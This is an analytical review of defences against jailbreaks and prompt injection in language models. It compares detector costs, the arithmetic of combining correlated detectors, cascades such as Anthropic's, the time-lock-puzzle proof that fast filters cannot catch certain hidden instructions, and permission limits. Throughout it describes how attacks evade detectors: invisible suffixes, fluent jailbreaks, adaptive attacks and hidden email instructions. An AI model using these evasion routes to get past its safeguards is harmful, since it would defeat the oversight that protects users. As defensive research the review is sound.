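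Yun and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on three standard image collections, including against adaptive attacks. They warn that detectors based only on simple transformations get weaker when an attacker prepares for them. Their experiments used classifiers with a fixed set of labels. The second test relies on those labels, so it would need changes to work on a model that writes captions.

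### The price of a second reading

The costs differ enormously, partly because some methods only inspect a file and others run a large model many times.

| Method | Work per input | Effect on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 68 seconds per conference paper | 0.09% of papers flagged |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | Under 0.3 seconds per PDF | 6.8% of academic papers flagged for their fonts |
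| Prism | 0.5 milliseconds, or about 12 seconds with rendering | 2.6% of Office files flagged |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | Ten answers and ten judgements | Less accurate answers |
| Erase-and-check, 20 tokens | Up to 21 filter runs | 2% to 3% of prompts flagged |

The times come from different computers and documents, so only the large differences are meaningful. Rendering a PDF and applying OCR took over 20 seconds on the machine that ran Liu and Ming's scanner. Prism saves time by rendering only when the file's rules don't determine what a person sees. Li estimates that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost all presentations would need rendering.

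SmoothLLM is the only method in the table that makes normal answers worse, because the user receives an answer to a garbled prompt. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Using ten copies also increases the computation needed to answer by about 900%, far more than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. JailGuard also needs a separate answer for every altered version of the input. With only two copies and 10% of characters randomly replaced, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1%.

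Erase-and-check takes little computation for a short suffix but much more for scattered tokens, because it then has to try every combination of deletions. With the small DistilBERT filter, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. An attacker who puts an invisible character inside every word would need far more than six. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions, which still caught more than 90% of attacks with 20-token suffixes but without the guarantee that comes from checking them all.

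Cost may also explain why a protection disappears on longer documents. Liu and Ming found that none of their 25 manipulations worked in Gemini 3's web chat on documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because the service was reading images of the pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked, and the service gave the user no sign that anything had changed.

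## Whether several detectors together are enough

Every detection signal misses some attacks, so developers usually combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Combinations have improved detection or cut costs in several tests. But detectors often fail on the same attacks, and adding more fast filters can't guarantee protection for every model. The argument for relying on a combination has four premises:

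1. Each detector misses some attacks.
2. Different detectors miss different attacks.
3. Combining detectors keeps false alarms tolerable.
4. An attacker can't satisfy all the detectors at once.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second is only partly true, the third depends on how the detectors work together, and the fourth holds mainly for checks that the attacker can't pass without giving up the attack.

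### Rules for combining detectors

A service can flag an input when at least one detector does (an any-alarm rule) or only when every detector does (an all-alarms rule). Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% |
| Any alarm | 99% | 1.99% |
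| All alarms | 81% | 0.01% |

A weighted score adds up the detectors' scores before applying a threshold, so two moderate suspicions can count as much as one strong one. Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz (2026), in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, combine this with the any-alarm rule. Their system has three layers with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, and it blocks an input if any score exceeds that layer's own threshold or if

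w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ > τ,

where the weights add up to 1. Inputs that fall just short of τ go to a further check. Suppose the weights are equal, each layer's threshold is 0.8 and τ is 0.6. An input with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 triggers no single layer, but its total is 0.63, so the system blocks it.

A cascade runs a detector that needs little computation on every input, and a more demanding one only on the inputs that the first flags. This takes far less computation than running both on every input, but an attack that the first detector misses never reaches the second.

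### Fluent jailbreaks as a shared blind spot

Each detector misses some attacks. Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks, and character counts miss a single homoglyph in a long document. A focus score doesn't apply when the user's own message is the attack, and a guard model doesn't flag a false description of a dog, because the description isn't harmful. Testers found a serious weakness even in Anthropic's best system, which is evidence against the view that a good enough guard model would make the other detectors unnecessary.

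An audit published in August 2026 shows that many defences can fail on the same attacks. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-plays and hypothetical stories, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested each defence separately: perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, self-denoised smoothing and semantic smoothing. Self-denoised smoothing hides random words and has the model fill them in, while semantic smoothing paraphrases the request. Both then take a vote over several versions of the request.

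| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% |

The perplexity filter raised no alarm in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often with the filter than without it, possibly because a separate rule based on token ratios stopped some prompts. The sixth defence monitored conversations in which the attacker split a harmful request over four turns. It raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the other conversations, so an alarm did not indicate an attack.

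The study contains 13,800 records, but far fewer independent tests. The 3,000 perplexity records come from the same 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so the averages depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The attacks were also visible and not adapted to the defences.

Pratap and colleagues never combined the six defences in their audit. Their perplexity filter never flagged these prompts, so it would add no detections to a system that raises an alarm whenever any one detector does. Other checks that look for odd text probably wouldn't add any either. The audit doesn't show that every type of detector misses these prompts, because none of the six was a dedicated guard model that blocks harmful requests.

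### What correlation does to the arithmetic

People who expect large gains from layers often multiply the miss rates. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, this gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The calculation is correct only if a miss by one detector says nothing about whether the other will miss too. In general, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses.

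| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% |

If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second detector still catches almost half of the attacks that the first one misses, but more than five times as many attacks get past both as you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

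Even a modest correlation can mean that the second detector is useless. Suppose the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 50%. The formula then puts the share of attacks missed by both at 0.05 + 0.15ρ, which reaches 10% when the correlation is only one third. The second detector then misses every attack that the first one misses. Developers therefore need to know how many of the first detector's misses the second one catches, which they can't work out from the correlation alone.

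### Do different detectors miss different attacks?

Security guidance routinely recommends layering safeguards, but whether the layers are diverse enough for this to work was long untested for language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this for seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna 7B: a windowed perplexity filter, a check for unusual tokens, a guard model, two probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a SmoothLLM-style vote over altered copies. For each safeguard, the researchers prepared attacks on 100 harmful requests and recorded which attacks succeeded.

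Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. To measure this, the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly without a safeguard. The successes in two such runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Among pairs without the guard model, request difficulty explained 71% of the association.

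The failures were therefore not independent, but the experiment can't show that the safeguards share a technical weakness. The figure of 0.62 also can't be used in the formula for joint misses, because the formula requires both detectors to receive the same input, and each safeguard here faced prompts made specifically for it. Two filters may both fail on the same request even though each might have caught the prompt that got past the other.

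When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same attack prompts, four almost never changed the model's answer. In the main experiment, the guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, voting over altered copies reduced it only to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. One of the probes separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attack prompts. Because nearly all the protection in this experiment came from the guard model, the number of layers was a poor indication of how much protection they provided.

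Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. A different kind of attack succeeded in 19% of cases instead of 3%, using a thirtieth of the computation. Vicuna is also an old and weakly protected model. The researchers chose it because they could measure whether safeguards fail together only if the safeguards sometimes failed.

The evidence is better for combining detectors that use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two guard models gave to about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger guard's than the two guards' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with that guard also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two guards did. The researchers had trained all three on similar examples, so the difference probably arises because the guards process the text,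 while the probe uses the protected model's internal activations.

This improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data. Equal weights worked nearly as well, however, so the result doesn't depend on a precise choice of weights.

### How many misses a second detector recovers

In *A Hybrid Perplexity-MAS Framework for Proactive Jailbreak Attack Detection* (2025), perplexity alone detected 53 of 75 jailbreaks. A system of three "agents" then examined the 22 that perplexity had missed and caught 14, bringing the total to 67 of 75, or 89.3%.

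The agents are fairly simple checks. One looks for phrases such as requests to ignore the rules, another for role-play and lists of commands, and the third measures word overlap with known jailbreaks. The system adds their scores with different weights. The checks can recognise a fluent jailbreak because they use information that perplexity doesn't measure.

The paper describes a different combination from the one it tested. In the described design, a perplexity filter runs first and sends only high-scoring prompts to the agents. The 22 missed jailbreaks had low perplexity, so the agents would never have received them. The improvement requires an any-alarm rule, with the agents checking every prompt the perplexity filter doesn't flag.

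The false alarm figures are also uncertain. The paper reports no false alarms on 75 harmless prompts, but the researchers had chosen the agents' threshold to produce that result. Even in an independent test, zero errors in 75 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The paper also lists a pass rate of 90.4% for harmless prompts, which contradicts the claim of no false alarms.

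Adding layers of detection doesn't always help. Prakash and colleagues tested their system on 60 prompt injections and 56 harmless prompts. Two layers, a list of suspicious patterns and a language model trained to recognise injections, caught 57 attacks with no false alarms. Adding a third layer, which checked the model's behaviour, caught no more attacks and raised one false alarm. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, caught 56 attacks on its own. The test is too small for a difference of one prompt to be evidence for or against a layer, but it gives no reason to assume that each new layer improves detection.

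### False alarms add up

Under an any-alarm rule, each new detector can also flag more harmless inputs. If four detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and make independent errors, the combined rate is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the combination catches 95% of attacks. Among a million inputs, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 39,400 false ones, so only about 0.24% of its alarms would be correct. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.25% of harmless inputs. With these stricter thresholds, each detector would miss more attacks.

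Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. If all four detectors wrongly flagged the same inputs, the combined rate would stay at 1%. Some overlap is likely, since source code and unusual scripts can cause false alarms in both perplexity filters and character counts. When false alarms overlap, adding a second detector helps less under an all-alarms rule, which flags an input only if every detector does. Two detectors with false alarm rates of 1% each and a correlation of 0.5 would both wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

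Measured rates can be much worse than such calculations suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted every safeguard that had an adjustable threshold so that it flagged 1% of a collection of general instructions. The complete combination refused 83% of their harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate safeguards' results, possibly because some safeguards change the prompt that later ones receive. These test prompts probably caused far more refusals than everyday messages would, because they came from collections designed to resemble harmful requests or to provoke unnecessary refusals. Still, a detector's 1% rate on one collection isn't enough to predict how often a whole combination will refuse prompts from another.

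### Using one detector to decide when to run another

Cascades avoid most of these false alarms because the first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to decide which prompts a guard model, Llama Guard, should examine. The test set had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. At the threshold with the best balance of missed attacks and false alarms, the detector reduced guard calls by 22.3% for the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% for the second. A higher threshold reduced them by 42.2% and 33.8%, with almost the same overall accuracy.

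Running the guard only on prompts that the entropy detector flags saves computation. But the service blocks a prompt only if both raise an alarm, so the combination can't catch an attack that the guard alone would miss. It can also miss attacks that the guard would have caught. All the attacks in the test contained a suffix that the entropy detector was built to find, but a plainly worded harmful request might never reach the guard.

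An invisible suffix could have the same effect if its bytes are too predictable to trigger the entropy detector. The guard would then never receive the harmful question that precedes the suffix, even though it might have recognised it. Before relying on this kind of gate, a developer could add a count of invisible characters as a second trigger for the guard.

Anthropic's cascade, the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers, has a more suitable first stage because its probe screens for harm rather than unusual text. In the December 2025 trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If the service had refused everything the probe flagged at that threshold, it would have refused more than 100 times as many requests.

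For these suspicious exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard.

Each z is a log-odds score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p can be read as a probability of harm. Suppose the probe estimates 90% and the guard 5%. Their scores are about 2.20 and −2.94, and the combined score is −0.12. This corresponds to a probability of 47%, which is much lower than the probe's estimate but still well above the guard's.

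The probe also replaces the most expensive part of Anthropic's earlier cascade, a smaller guard model that sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The smaller guard accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it had to read everything. Replacing it helped make the cascade about eight times cheaper.

### Satisfying every detector at once

An attacker who knows which detectors a service uses can adapt an input to all of them. Shi and colleagues tested attacks adapted to one defence at a time, and these matched or beat unadapted attacks in 16 of 24 comparisons.

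Defenders can reply that each additional check leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from. This argument is most convincing when passing a check means giving up the attack. For example, a suffix of variation selectors can't pass a filter that rejects every unexpected variation selector. The attacker would have to use another method, perhaps a fluent jailbreak. That might work, but it would no longer be imperceptible, so a reviewer or a guard model could read it.

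Statistical detectors limit an attacker less because many different inputs can have an acceptable score. Ordinary language passes both a perplexity filter and a character count, so adding the second check does not make a fluent jailbreak harder to write. Combining a perplexity filter with a check on meaning works better, because the harmful request must stay clear enough for the protected model to interpret, which also gives a guard a chance to detect it.

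Measuring how much harder several detectors make an attack requires testing the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their full combination of safeguards, more attacks succeeded than expected from the results for each safeguard alone, in every comparison precise enough to tell. For their earlier cascade without probes, Cunningham and colleagues report that no one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. Experts outside the programme did, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Combining detectors can therefore make attacks slower and more laborious without making them impossible.

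### Why fast filters have a theoretical limit

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This limit remains however many fast filters a service combines.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers think extra computers don't speed up the solution, because each step depends on the previous one. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that looks like random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts normally chooses between words at random, but the attacker makes it use the puzzle's numbers to choose instead. The result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model has enough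 time to recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) specify how much faster than the model the filter has to be. If the model takes t steps, the filter takes t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the model takes a trillion steps and ε = 0.5, the filter takes only a million. The theorem describes what happens as these numbers grow, so it doesn't give the size at which a real guard model becomes too small.

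Adding more filters doesn't avoid this limit, because four fast filters run in sequence still amount to one fast filter. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as long as the hidden signal survives the rewriting.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every model behaves this way. The model in the proof has a special mode for finding and solving puzzles, and the 2025 paper acknowledges this behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) draws a broader conclusion than the theorem supports for any particular model.

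Ball and colleagues give a good reply in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Someone who imposes a filter from outside, without access to a model's internals, needs it to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This argument is strongest against a regulator who wants one external filter for all companies' models, and weaker against a company that can inspect and train the one model it wants to protect.

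Filters that check answers face a separate limit, even if they run longer than the model. The proof of this limit assumes that nobody can directly measure how harmful an answer is when it appears, as with a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. The limit matters less for recipes for known weapons, since a filter can recognise many of those from the text.

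Both limits concern filters outside the model. Anthropic's probes and the attention-based detectors use the model's own computations, so the theorem on prompt filters doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they work either. The theorem also doesn't weaken the case for removing invisible characters, because its proof relies on a message hidden in the choice of ordinary words.

### Removing the channel or limiting the damage

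A detector has to judge each input correctly, but a service can reduce the number of judgements it needs by removing the channel that carries the attack or by limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds. The table shows the expected effect of each approach on four attacks.

| Attack | Detection | Removing the channel | Limiting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in tag characters | Character counts can find it | Stripping the characters stops it | Prevents forbidden actions, not false answers |
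| Jailbreak with an invisible suffix | Character counts or a guard can find it | Stripping leaves only the visible request | Doesn't prevent a harmful answer |
| Fluent jailbreak | A guard may recognise it | No channel to remove | Doesn't prevent a harmful answer |
| Photograph with altered pixels | A second reading may disagree | Compression may weaken the change | Prevents forbidden actions, not a false description |

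Removing a channel is the best choice when a service doesn't need it, and services usually don't need tag characters. Removal is less suitable for zero-width characters, because some languages need them. Photographs have no separate channel to remove, because an attacker uses the same colour values as the picture itself.

Limiting actions is most useful for assistants that can send messages, spend money or change files. Prakash and colleagues describe several designs that do this. In one, a quarantined model reads untrusted content, while a privileged model carries out sensitive tasks without receiving that content directly. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward private documents. The quarantined model may misread the email and write a false summary, but it has no access to the tool that sends documents. The design does not rely on a detector to recognise the instruction,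 but it makes the assistant slower and less flexible, because useful tasks sometimes require acting on an email's contents.

A written warning to the model is easier to add but less dependable. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, but the most successful attack still worked in 94.6% of cases in a test with calendar entries. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction after the untrusted content telling the model not to reveal private information, the success rate fell to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for the older Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so the warning probably accounts for most of the improvement. The warning can also interfere when users want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

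A warning works only if the model obeys it, while withholding a permission works regardless. But withholding permissions can't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a crime or a biased assessment of a job applicant. Services that produce such answers still need detectors or human review, even if they have removed every invisible character and restricted every tool.
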